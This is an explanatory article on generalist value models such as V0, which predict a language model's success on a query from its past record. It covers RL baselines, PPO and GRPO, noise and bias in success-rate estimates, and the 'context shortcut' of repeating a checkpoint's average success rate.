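# Historical success rates as a shortcut in training generalist value models

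## What a generalist value model predicts

A generalist value model estimates how likely a language model is to answer a question correctly. It receives the question and a record of the language model's past successes and failures, so it can make estimates for many language models, including ones absent from its training data. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where training runs more smoothly with a good estimate of how well a model was likely to do. The estimate also helps choose which of several language models should handle a question.

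### Rewards, baselines and advantages

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling answers from it, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, a short program can score them. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and replaced the learned reward model used in earlier training with the checking program.

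*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the value model described below, discusses an example problem. The task is to find the smallest possible value of |z − 1 − i|, to the nearest whole number, for a complex number z such that z − 4/z is purely imaginary. The condition puts z either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2 around the origin. The point 1 + i lies inside the circle, √2 from its centre, so the nearest point of the circle is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, away, which rounds to 1.

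The language model in training is the *policy*, the problem is the *query*, and one complete written solution is a *rollout*. The checker gives a rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is 1, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning earns nothing. (A rollout that overlooks the circle and measures the distance to the imaginary axis arrives at exactly 1, and collects the full reward.)

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts and two are correct. Training subtracts a *baseline*, the reward the policy could expect on this query, from each actual reward. The difference is the *advantage*:

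advantage = reward − baseline

With a baseline of 0.25, a correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. On an easier query, where seven rollouts in eight succeed, a correct rollout gets +0.125 and a wrong one −0.875. Each update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it for those in rollouts with negative ones. The change is proportional to the size of the advantage, so rare successes and surprising failures have the largest effect.

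A baseline fixed before sampling changes the noise in the update but not its average direction. Rewards vary between 0 and 1 from one rollout to the next, and subtracting a good estimate of the expected reward removes much of the noise this causes. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the V0 team, derives a bound on the variance of the update that grows with the baseline's squared error. It treats the policy's true probability of success on the query as the ideal baseline. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, because it would mean averaging over every answer the policy might write, so the main training methods approximate it in different ways.

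### How PPO and GRPO get their baselines

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, learns its baseline. A second network, the *value model* or critic, takes the query together with whatever part of the answer exists so far and outputs an expected reward. When the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, this number has a simple meaning, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, spell out: it is the probability that a continuation from that point succeeds. Training minimises the squared gap between prediction and outcome, averaged over all positions in all rollouts:

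loss = average of (V(s) − R)²

Here s is the query plus the answer so far, and R is the reward the finished rollout received. In the simplest setting a token's advantage is R − V(s), so PPO can in principle give different tokens in one rollout different credit, but its critics are not very good at this. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated the true success probability at intermediate points by sampling many continuations from each. The estimates often jumped from one step to the next while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Wang and colleagues checked only whether a critic got the direction of such changes right. It did no better than chance, getting the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end.

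The other complaint is about memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of both. The values it has to predict also change as the policy trains. Suppose training lifts the policy's success rate on the complex-number problem from 0.25 to 0.6. A value model that still outputs 0.25 produces an average advantage of +0.35, which makes ordinary rollouts look like good ones. To avoid this, PPO has to keep retraining the value model in step with the policy. Zhang and colleagues call this the "coupling dilemma".

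*DeepSeekMath* proposed dropping the value model altogether. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same query and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For the group with two successes in eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The group mean is always up to date because it comes from the current policy, but it is noisy when the group is small. If the true success rate is 0.25, the mean of four rollouts has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.05 for the 64 rollouts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used. A worse problem is that, at the same success rate, nearly a third of groups of four contain no successes. Every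 reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from those four rollouts.

GRPO has not made value models obsolete. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes a way to train critics that, with a single rollout per query, matches or beats a group-based method on models from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO on control tasks, short maths problems and long terminal sessions. GRPO overtook PPO in some settings once batches were large enough, but in others PPO stayed ahead at every batch size tested. So a value model that needed no retraining would still be useful.

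### V0 and the capability context

PPO's value model stores what it has learned about the policy in its own weights, which is why a change in the policy forces a change in the weights. V0, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, takes the policy as an input instead. It computes

V(x, C) ≈ probability that the policy solves x, given C

where x is the query and C is the *capability context*, a set of pairs (x₁, r₁), …, (x_N, r_N). Each pair holds an earlier query and a 1 or 0 for whether this policy solved it. The main experiments used 256 pairs. To judge a later *checkpoint*, meaning a saved version of the policy from further on in training, one supplies that checkpoint's record in place of the old one. V0's weights stay as they are.

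Zhang and colleagues use the complex-number problem to show that a partly written answer does not always reveal how able its writer is. Some earlier work had assumed that it does, and that a value model could therefore do without the context. They gave the problem to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and to one with 4 billion. Both set z = x + yi, separated out the real part, and correctly derived the axis and the circle, in nearly identical text. The larger model then used the fact that √2 is less than 2 to place the point inside the circle, and finished by geometry. The smaller one switched to x = 2cos θ, y = 2sin θ and went wrong in the trigonometry. A value model that receives only the text has to give both openings about the same value, although the right value is close to 1 for the larger model and close to 0 for the smaller one.

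One hand-picked problem is weak evidence of how often this happens. The frequency hardly matters for V0, because it makes its prediction at "state zero", before the policy has written anything. The only text at that point is the query, which is the same for every policy, so any information V0 has about the policy must come from the context.

Predicting this early has two practical uses. During GRPO training, V0 takes outcomes from the previous step as context and estimates the success rate on each query in the next batch. The trainer can then assign fewer rollouts to queries that the policy has mastered or has no chance of solving, and more to those likely to produce a mix of successes and failures. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each query received between 2 and 128 rollouts. After training, V0 can also route queries by scoring each available language model on a query, using records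 that account for cost, and sending the query to the model with the highest score. The experiments used eleven open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The prediction became part of the baseline itself only in V0.5, which combines it with the mean of a few fresh rollouts.

### From text to a table

V0 makes its prediction by filling in a missing label in a table. Each past query is a row labeled with its outcome, and the new query is the row without a label. V0 has three components, and Zhang and colleagues train only the middle one.

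V0 first runs the new query and every query in the context through Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the smallest model in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), and keeps that model's weights frozen. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, here 1,024 of them, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A query gets the same 1,024 numbers at this stage whichever policy V0 is assessing.

The numbers in an embedding work poorly as table columns because each aspect of the text is spread over many of them, whereas a column in an ordinary table measures one thing, such as age or income. The trainable component, the "residual query adapter", rearranges them. It holds 168 learned vectors, which act as probes. (The paper calls them "static queries", a term from attention mechanisms that is unrelated to queries put to a policy.) Each probe extracts six numbers from the embedding, which makes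 1,008 columns, and a small generator adjusts the probes to suit each text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a probe might come to track something like arithmetic complexity, but this only illustrates the intent, since training rewards the adapter for useful columns whether or not a person could name what they measure.

The last component, TabPFN, fills in the missing label. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it once, on around 100 million artificial tables. They generated each table from a random causal model, hid some of the labels, and trained the network to restore them. Given a real table it has never processed, TabPFN takes the labelled rows as context and predicts the rest in a single forward pass, with no fitting to the new data. The result approximates a Bayesian prediction:

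P(r | x, C) = ∫ P(r | x, M) P(M | C) dM

M stands for a possible rule linking the columns to success. The formula averages the predictions of all these rules, giving more weight to those that fit the record better. If a checkpoint has solved most of its algebra problems and failed most of its geometry problems, rules that separate the two get a high weight. A new geometry problem should then receive a low probability even if the checkpoint does well overall. The main purpose of V0 is to capture such differences between queries.

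V0's table has 256 rows and 1,008 columns, well within the limits of 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns that the Prior Labs Team's *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gives for the version V0 uses. That version processes columns in groups of three, which is why each probe yields a multiple of three columns. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) handles a million rows and 6,000 columns, so a successor to V0 could take in far longer records.

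To train the adapter, Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on maths problems with three open models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and saved roughly 247 checkpoints of each. They sampled ten rollouts for each pair of checkpoint and query and treated the share that succeeded as the true value. They used a threshold of 0.5 to classify queries as solved or failed.

### Three measures of a good prediction

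Zhang and colleagues score value models in three ways. An invented example with two checkpoints and two queries can show all three.

| Checkpoint and query | Share of ten rollouts that succeeded | Value model's prediction | Checkpoint's average, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, query A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Early, query B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Late, query A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Late, query B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

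*Within-checkpoint AUC* (the paper's "Intra-Context AUC") is the chance that the value model ranks a solved query above a failed one for the same checkpoint. Both checkpoints in the table solve A and fail B. The value model gives A the higher number each time (0.5 against 0.2 and 0.8 against 0.5), so it scores a perfect 1. Guessing scores 0.5, as does any model that gives all of a checkpoint's queries the same number, because a tie counts as half.

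*Cross-checkpoint accuracy* holds the query fixed and compares checkpoints. The late checkpoint does better on A, and the value model's prediction for it is higher (0.8 against 0.5). The value model also orders the checkpoints correctly on B (0.5 against 0.2), so its accuracy is 100%. The measure depends only on the order of the predictions, although the paper calls it "Pairwise Calibration Accuracy".

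*Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the prediction and the share of rollouts that succeeded. The gaps in the table are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the error is 0.025. The name is again a little misleading, because a model that answered 0.5 every time would have an error of 0.13 even though it would be well calibrated in the usual sense, since half of all these rollouts succeed.

The predictions in the last column of the table ignore the query and repeat the *checkpoint success rate*, the share of all the checkpoint's past rollouts that succeeded. They still order the two checkpoints correctly on both queries, for a cross-checkpoint accuracy of 100%, and they lower the calibration error from 0.13 to 0.09. Only the within-checkpoint AUC of 0.5 shows that they ignore the query. V0 can easily estimate the success rate from its contexts, which keep each checkpoint's natural mix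 of successes and failures. A record with 77 successes among 256 outcomes points to a success rate of about 30%, whatever the queries were about. V0 needs the record to tell one policy from another, but it can also use the record to lower its training loss without examining the query, which is called the *context shortcut*.

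## Estimating success rates from rollout histories

Trainers can't observe a checkpoint's true success rate, so they estimate it by averaging past rollouts. This average can be wrong if the rollouts are few, out of date, or drawn from an unusual set of queries. The context shortcut can be no more accurate than the average it repeats. The same errors affect the labels that researchers use to train and test value models.

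### Two averages from one table

Imagine a table with a row for each query and a column for each checkpoint, where each cell holds the outcomes of that checkpoint's rollouts on that query. Averaging down a column gives the checkpoint success rate, and averaging along a row gives the query success rate. Zhang and colleagues define them as

μ(C) = (sum of all outcomes recorded for checkpoint C) / N_C

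D_x = (sum of all outcomes recorded for query x) / M_x

Each outcome is 1 or 0, N_C is the number of rollouts on record for the checkpoint, and M_x is the number of recorded attempts at the query. Zhang and colleagues call D_x "query difficulty", although a high value means an easy query. They do not give V0 either success rate as an input, but compute both to check whether V0's errors depend on them.

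Zhang and colleagues trained the policies on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and saved a checkpoint after every 1,024 training samples. For each checkpoint, they kept the training rollouts and generated over 10,000 more on held-out queries.

They split this material in two ways. The first imitates an ordinary training run by using the training rollouts as the test set and training V0 on the held-out queries. The second is stricter. It first splits the queries by ID number, so that V0 never trains on a test query, and leaves about 200 test queries per checkpoint. In both cases, about half of the remaining material goes into a context pool, from which they draw 256 pairs at a time. The stricter split's pool has about 1,500 candidates per checkpoint.

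V0 learns to predict between 200 and 800 examples per checkpoint. Unlike the contexts, these examples contain equal numbers of solved and failed queries, so they can't be used to estimate μ(C) because their success rate is 0.5 however good the checkpoint is.

### Noise from small samples

*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), a paper on ordering training problems by difficulty, uses separate symbols for a policy's true success rate on a problem and for the rate in a handful of sampled answers. The usual size of the gap between them is the standard error. For n independent rollouts with a true success rate of p, it is

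standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 for 10 rollouts, 0.09 for 32 and 0.03 for 256. About a third of the time, the observed rate from 10 rollouts will be 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher. *DRIFT* (2026), which weights training problems by their pass rates, notes that rates from 8 or 16 rollouts fluctuate substantially between epochs (passes through the data) even when the model stays the same.

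A policy can also fail every recorded attempt and still have a success rate well above zero. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, calculate that a policy with no successes in 16 attempts could have a true success rate as high as 0.171, at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 0.26 for ten attempts.

The checkpoint success rate is easier to estimate because it pools many queries. The number of queries matters most, since rollouts on the same query largely repeat the same information. Suppose a checkpoint has a success rate of 0.9 on half of all queries and 0.1 on the rest. One rollout on each of 256 random queries gives a standard error of 0.031. Ten rollouts on each of those queries, or 2,560 in total, lower it only to 0.026, whereas one rollout on each of 2,560 random queries would lower it to 0.010.

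A context of 256 pairs therefore estimates the average to within about six percentage points either way. Estimates for particular kinds of query are much less precise. If the pairs cover ten topics evenly, each topic gets about 26, and the standard error for a topic is about 0.10. Zhang and colleagues' test of context sizes is consistent with this. With 32 pairs, V0 already ordered two checkpoints correctly 76.5% of the time, but its within-checkpoint AUC was only 0.538, barely better than guessing. With 256 pairs the figures were 83.9% and 0.705, and with 512 they were 85.6% and 0.733.

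Noise can make identical policies look like specialists. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five policies from one vision-language model on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and sampled 16 answers from each policy on 240 test problems. They counted a problem as covered if a policy's success rate on it was at least 0.10. Choosing the policy with the highest measured success rate on each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single policy. They then randomly shuffled each problem's 80 outcomes among the five policies to remove any real differences between them, and the advantage was still 9.6 points on average. When they instead chose policies using half of the answers and scored them on the other half, the advantage shrank to 2 points.

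### What a cut at 0.5 does to the labels

Labeling queries by cutting their ten-rollout averages at 0.5 makes the noise worse near the cutoff. The table gives the chance that a query is labeled "solved", which requires at least five successes.

| True success rate | Chance of the label "solved" |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 95% |

More than a third of queries with a true success rate of 0.4 get the wrong label, and a sixth of those with a true rate of 0.6 do too. With 100 rollouts per query, the share mislabeled at 0.4 would fall to about 3%.

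These mistakes limit the within-checkpoint AUC that a value model can reach. When a query with a true rate of 0.6 and one with a true rate of 0.4 get different labels, the labels are the wrong way round about 10% of the time. A value model that output both true rates exactly would still be marked wrong in those cases. Cross-checkpoint accuracy uses the averages without the cut, but it is also noisy. The difference between two ten-rollout averages can have a standard error of 0.22, far more than a policy is likely to improve between neighbouring checkpoints.

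If the labels in a context come from the same cut, their average also differs from the checkpoint's success rate. A checkpoint with a success rate of 0.2 on every query would have only 3% of its record marked as solved, and one with a rate of 0.7 would have 95%. The cut exaggerates the difference between weak and strong checkpoints, which would make them easier to tell apart but would make the average wrong as a baseline.

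### Staleness

Combining rollouts from many training steps reduces noise, but the policy keeps changing, so the older rollouts describe a policy that no longer exists. A common compromise is an exponential moving average, which moves the estimate a fixed fraction w of the way towards each new batch:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest batch average

*CARE* (2026), a method for controlling how long video models reason, tracks a policy's pass rate this way with w = 0.01. The pass rate on a single batch would be a poor estimate because some batches are much harder than others.

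The cost is a lag. Suppose the policy improves by g points per step and the estimate trails it by L points. The next step widens the gap to L + g, and then the update closes a fraction w of it. The gap stops changing when L = (1 − w)(L + g), which gives

L = g(1 − w) / w

With w = 0.1 and an improvement of 0.5 points per step, the estimate trails by 4.5 points, so using it as a baseline would give ordinary rollouts an average advantage of +0.045. But its random error is about 23% of a single batch's. With w = 0.01, the random error falls to 7%, but the estimate trails by 99 steps' worth of improvement.

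The success rate of a single query goes out of date faster, because training uses each query only once per epoch. With 17,000 queries in batches of 512, an epoch takes 33 steps, over which the same policy would gain more than 16 points on average. Zhang and colleagues tried using each query's rate from the previous epoch in place of V0's prediction. It ranked queries fairly well for a given checkpoint, with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.86, presumably because hard queries tend to stay hard. But it ordered two checkpoints correctly only 37% to 43% of the time, perhaps because the old rate stays the same until the query is used again, which produces ties, and a tie counts as a mistake.

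Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, keep counts of successes and failures for each query. At each update they shrink the old counts by a factor λ, add back a little of the starting value, and add the new outcomes. The resulting estimates had a rank correlation above 0.5 with measured success rates on maths, planning and geometry tasks. A version that measured every query only once, at the start, did reasonably well early in training, then got worse as the policy changed.

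They also prove a bound on the error, for a true rate that drifts by at most δ per step:

error now < λ(previous error + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η

where η is an allowance for sampling noise. The bound is less reassuring than it looks. Applied step after step, it settles at a value above 0.5, and guessing 0.5 for every query would never do worse than that. The measured correlations are much better evidence that the method works.

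Other methods discount old rollouts differently. *SERA* (2026), which sets the number of rollouts for each query, shrinks the old counts at the end of every epoch, even for queries with no new rollouts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts old rollouts more heavily when the policy has changed more.

### Selection effects

Even a large, recent record can give a misleading success rate if the attempts in it are not representative. The invented history below covers three queries at an early and a late checkpoint, and each filled cell has enough rollouts to make noise negligible.

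| Query | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Query success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | not tried | 0.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C | not tried | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Checkpoint success rate | 0.375 | 0.675 | |

Query C has the highest success rate, but only the late checkpoint tried it. That checkpoint did better on B, so C is harder than B. Query A looks harder than it is because only the weaker, early checkpoint tried it. The checkpoint averages also understate the gap between the two checkpoints, because the early one's average includes the easiest query and the late one's includes the hardest.

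Training can also distort the record by throwing rollouts away. Some methods discard GRPO groups that are all right or all wrong, because the policy learns nothing from them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, worked out what this does to the average. If a query has a true success rate of p and each group has G rollouts, the expected mean of the groups that survive is

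(p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G)

Success rates estimated from rollout histories are biased if training discarded the groups in which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed. Each remaining group contains at least one success and one failure, so hard queries look easier than they are and easy ones look harder. With groups of eight, the expected estimate is 0.18 for a query with a true success rate of 0.1, and 0.82 for one with a true rate of 0.9. Recording the outcomes before filtering avoids this bias, because the mean of an unfiltered group is correct on average.

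The effect on a checkpoint's average can be even larger, because some queries disappear from its record. Suppose an early checkpoint never solves half of the queries and has a success rate of 0.5 on the others. A late checkpoint always solves the half that the early one never solves, and also has a rate of 0.5 on the others. Their true averages are 0.25 and 0.75. After discarding, both records contain only the queries with a rate of 0.5, so both averages are 0.5.

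*CurveRL* (2026) keeps a record of this kind, a sliding window of recent pass rates that includes a query only if its rate is strictly between 0 and 1. This filter is reasonable for weighting the queries that still produce a learning signal, but it would make the window's mean a bad estimate of the policy's success rate.

Unequal numbers of rollouts cause a milder version of the same problem. When V0 controls the budget, one query can receive 2 rollouts and another 128. If the first has a success rate of 0.9 and the second 0.5, pooling all 130 rollouts gives an average of 0.51, although the mean over the two queries is 0.7. Averaging within each query first, and then across queries, avoids this distortion.

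### Separating ability from difficulty

Educational testing has long dealt with the first of these selection effects, since students who sit different tests also have averages that nobody can compare directly. The Rasch model handles it by giving each test taker one ability and each question one difficulty. In the form that *RIDE* (2025) applies to language models and maths problems, the chance of success p satisfies

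log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − difficulty

The left side is the log-odds of success. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and p is 0.5. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question.

The history above has just enough information to fit this model. Both checkpoints tried query B. The early one has log-odds of −1.10 there and the late one has +1.10, so the late checkpoint's ability is 2.20 higher. On query A the early checkpoint has log-odds of 0, so the late one should have 2.20, which is a success rate of 0.90. On query C the late checkpoint has log-odds of 0.41, so the early one should have −1.79, which is a success rate of 0.14.

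| Query | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 (filled in) | 0.70 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.14 (filled in) | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Mean of all three | 0.30 | 0.75 | |

Query C, which looked easiest, is now the hardest. The gap between the checkpoints has grown from 0.30 to 0.45.

All of this depends on query B, which connects the two checkpoints. If no query or chain of queries connected them, the data could not show whether a checkpoint was strong or its queries were easy. If every checkpoint had tried every query equally often, the raw averages would already rank checkpoints and queries correctly under this model. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which used the Rasch model to develop a physics test, lists the separation of ability from difficulty as one of the model's main attractions, because the estimates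 hold up when the population of students changes.

The model can also update an old success rate. If only the early checkpoint's rate of 0.25 on B were available, adding the 2.20 gain in ability estimated from other queries would give an estimate of 0.75 for the late checkpoint without a new rollout on B. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) uses a model from the same family, item response theory, to predict rollout accuracy during training and adjust problem difficulty.

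The Rasch model's weak point is its assumption that each checkpoint has a single ability. This implies that the same queries are hardest for every checkpoint, which doesn't hold when a checkpoint improves at algebra but not at geometry. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which recommends item response theory for AI benchmarks, notes that checking a proof may require a different ability from writing one. Zhang and colleagues describe an ideal value model as a baseline computed from μ(C) and D_x, plus a correction for the particular checkpoint and query. A Rasch model can supply the baseline but not the correction.

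To test how much correction there is to find, Cakiroglu and colleagues repeated their shuffling experiment while holding fixed the number of successes on each problem and for each policy. If the Rasch model is right, these totals contain all the information about difficulty and ability, so any remaining pattern must come from particular pairings of policy and problem. For the five policies that differed only in their random seed, they found no significant pattern at the 0.10 threshold (p = 0.063), although the test would miss a real advantage of five points about half the time. When they combined those policies with five trained from a smaller model, the data clearly contradicted the Rasch model (p < 0.001).

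## The case for training the shortcut away

Zhang and colleagues treat the context shortcut as a defect and change V0's training loss to remove it. They prove that a value model can lower its loss by repeating the checkpoint's success rate, and they predict that ordinary training will lead it to do this instead of using the query. The proof is correct, but the prediction depends on how neural networks learn, and the evidence on that is mixed.

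### What the average is worth

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, is −log₂ p for each outcome, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened. For a predicted success probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit either way. For a prediction of 0.9, it is 0.15 bits if the policy succeeds and 3.32 bits if it fails.

Suppose a weak checkpoint and a strong one each attempt equal numbers of easy and hard queries, with these true success rates:

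| Checkpoint | Easy queries | Hard queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Half of all rollouts succeed, so a value model with no information can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per rollout. A value model that repeats the checkpoint's average predicts 0.3 for the weak checkpoint. Its loss is then 1.74 bits on each success and 0.51 on each failure, which averages 0.88 bits because 30% of that checkpoint's rollouts succeed. The strong checkpoint succeeds 70% of the time, so the average loss there is also 0.88 bits. Repeating the average therefore reduces the loss by about 0.12 bits per rollout without using the query. A value model that output all four true rates would have a loss of 0.73 bits, a further reduction of 0.15.

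Zhang and colleagues write this division as

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

where Y is the outcome, X the query and C the capability context. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The left side is everything the query and the context together reveal about the outcome, 0.27 bits in the example. The first term on the right is what the context reveals alone (0.12), and the second is what the query adds for someone who already has the context (0.15). Zhang and colleagues call the first term the "context shortcut" and the second "causal reasoning".

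Their first theorem says that the shortcut is worth something whenever checkpoints differ in their success rates. The proof uses the binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is the lowest average cost a model can reach by making the same prediction for every rollout when a share p of them succeed. Plotted against p, it forms an arch that rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at p = 1. A straight line between two points on an arch runs below it, so the average of two entropies is lower than the entropy of the average. This is Jensen's inequality:

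average of H(μ(C)) < H(average of μ(C))

The left side is the loss of a value model that repeats each checkpoint's success rate, μ(C), and the right side is the loss of one that uses a single average for all checkpoints. In the example, 0.88 is less than 1.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the saving, which depends heavily on how much the checkpoints' average success rates differ. If the averages were 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.3 and 0.7, the saving would be only 0.007 bits. The shortcut arises from mixing early checkpoints with late ones, or small models with large ones, and is almost absent among neighbouring checkpoints from one training run.

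### A loss that cancels the average

The remedy is to train V0 partly on comparisons between queries from the same checkpoint. V0 computes a score s(x, C) for each query and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the score is the log-odds of success. For a solved query x₊ and a failed query x₋ from one checkpoint, the ranking loss is

ranking loss = −log σ( s(x₊, C) − s(x₋, C) )

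The loss uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from game results. It falls as the solved query's score rises above the failed one's. A value model that repeats the average success rate gives both queries the same score, so the difference is 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2), which is no better than guessing.

The second theorem generalises this. If some quantity b(C) raises or lowers every score for a checkpoint equally, then

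(s(x₊, C) + b(C)) − (s(x₋, C) + b(C)) = s(x₊, C) − s(x₋, C)

The offset cancels, so it changes neither the ranking loss nor its gradient.

This also means the ranking loss can't correct a bad offset. The right scores for the weak checkpoint are 0 on easy queries and −2.20 on hard ones, which correspond to success rates of 0.5 and 0.1. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the ranking loss the same but raises the predicted success rates to 0.99 and 0.94. A value model with this offset could rank the weak checkpoint above the strong one on every query, and its predictions would be useless for deciding how many rollouts a query needs. They would do even more damage in V0.5, where Zhang and colleagues include V0's prediction in the baseline, so an error in it can shift the advantages of all rollouts for a query.

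For this reason V0 keeps the cross-entropy as well:

loss = 0.25 × ranking loss + 0.75 × cross-entropy

Adding the ranking loss weakens the incentive to use the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because cross-entropy still has three quarters of the weight. In the two-checkpoint example, repeating the averages lowers the combined loss by 0.09 bits, and moving from there to the true rates lowers it by a further 0.19. With cross-entropy alone, the reductions are 0.12 and 0.15. Using the query therefore lowers the combined loss by about twice as much as repeating the averages does, compared with about a quarter more under cross-entropy alone.

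The two losses can also favour different predictions. If every label came from a single rollout, the true log-odds would minimise both. But V0 labels queries as solved or failed by averaging ten rollouts and applying a threshold of 0.5, which the weak checkpoint would reach on a hard query only 0.2% of the time. If the ranking pairs use these labels, the ranking loss is lowest when the weak checkpoint's easy queries score 6.9 above its hard ones, while the true gap in log-odds is 2.2. The cross-entropy then has to keep the predictions from becoming too extreme, which is another reason to give it most of the weight.

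### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem compares a value model that repeats the average with one that has no information. That comparison can't show what a model ends up learning, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs the true probability for each combination of query and checkpoint. In the example, a value model that has learned only the averages has a cross-entropy of 0.88 bits and could reach 0.73.

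Zhang and colleagues argue that the average is an "easy statistical correlation" compared with the complicated relation between query and context, so gradient descent will fit it first, "leading to the shortcut solution". They give no proof, and their argument combines two claims, that a network learns the average first and that it then stops there. A network could instead go on to learn about the query, in which case the shortcut would only be a stage of training.

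The average also differs from most of the shortcuts that worry researchers, because it remains true after training. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical shortcut that does not. A network was trained on chest X-rays selected so that all those showing an enlarged heart came from one type of scan and all the normal ones from another, a perfect association that the full image collection does not have. The network reached 97.9% accuracy on images with the same pattern and about 40% once the pattern was reversed. A strong checkpoint, by contrast, is more likely to solve a new query than a weak one. The V0 paper accepts this, and its ideal value model uses the average too. So repeating the average does harm only if it keeps the value model from learning about the query.

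The term "causal reasoning" promises too much as well. The information can be divided in the opposite order:

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; C | X)

In the example, easy queries have an average success rate of 0.7 and hard ones 0.3, so knowing only the query saves 0.12 bits and adding the context saves another 0.15. This division would make query difficulty the shortcut and knowledge of the policy the reasoning.

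The 0.15 bits from the query also require no insight into a particular checkpoint. In log-odds, the weak checkpoint's success rates on easy and hard queries are 0 and −2.20, and the strong one's are 2.20 and 0. The gap between easy and hard queries is therefore the same for both checkpoints, as the Rasch model assumes. A value model of that form could gain all 0.27 bits and reach the lowest possible ranking loss. Neither part of the combined loss specifically requires V0 to find the strengths and weaknesses of particular checkpoints.

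### Do networks stop at simple cues?

The claim that networks learn averages first has good support. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained networks to assign labels arranged in a hierarchy, so that some labels were much more common than others. Early in training, the networks gave nearly the same output for every input, and it approached the average label. They learned to tell the inputs apart only later.

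Rubruck and colleagues proved why simple linear networks begin by predicting the average label for every input. Such a network learns a task as a sum of separate patterns, and it learns the strongest patterns fastest. A bias term, a learned number added whatever the input, strengthens the pattern that all inputs share, which produces the average label. Image networks without bias terms began the same way because the images resembled one another. This early phase disappeared when the researchers removed the resemblance by putting each type of image in its own part of a larger picture. People who learned a version of the task over three days also began with responses biased towards the common labels.

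V0 would have to do slightly more than these networks, since the average it needs differs between checkpoints. However, its TabPFN component probably supplies that average before training starts. If a table's columns contain nothing useful about the outcome, the natural Bayesian prediction is the success rate in the record. The untrained system does use the query to some extent, since the within-checkpoint AUC was 0.621 when Zhang and colleagues gave a frozen TabPFN the raw embeddings without an adapter.

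Research on other tasks also finds that networks learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), which argues for more study of how networks change during training, reviews experiments in which networks first learned differences between class averages, then how pairs of features vary together, and later more complicated statistics. It also suggests that networks may instead favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns happen to be common in natural data. Both explanations predict that V0 would learn the checkpoint's average before a weakness in geometry, because the average is simple and helps with every query, whereas the weakness matters only for geometry.

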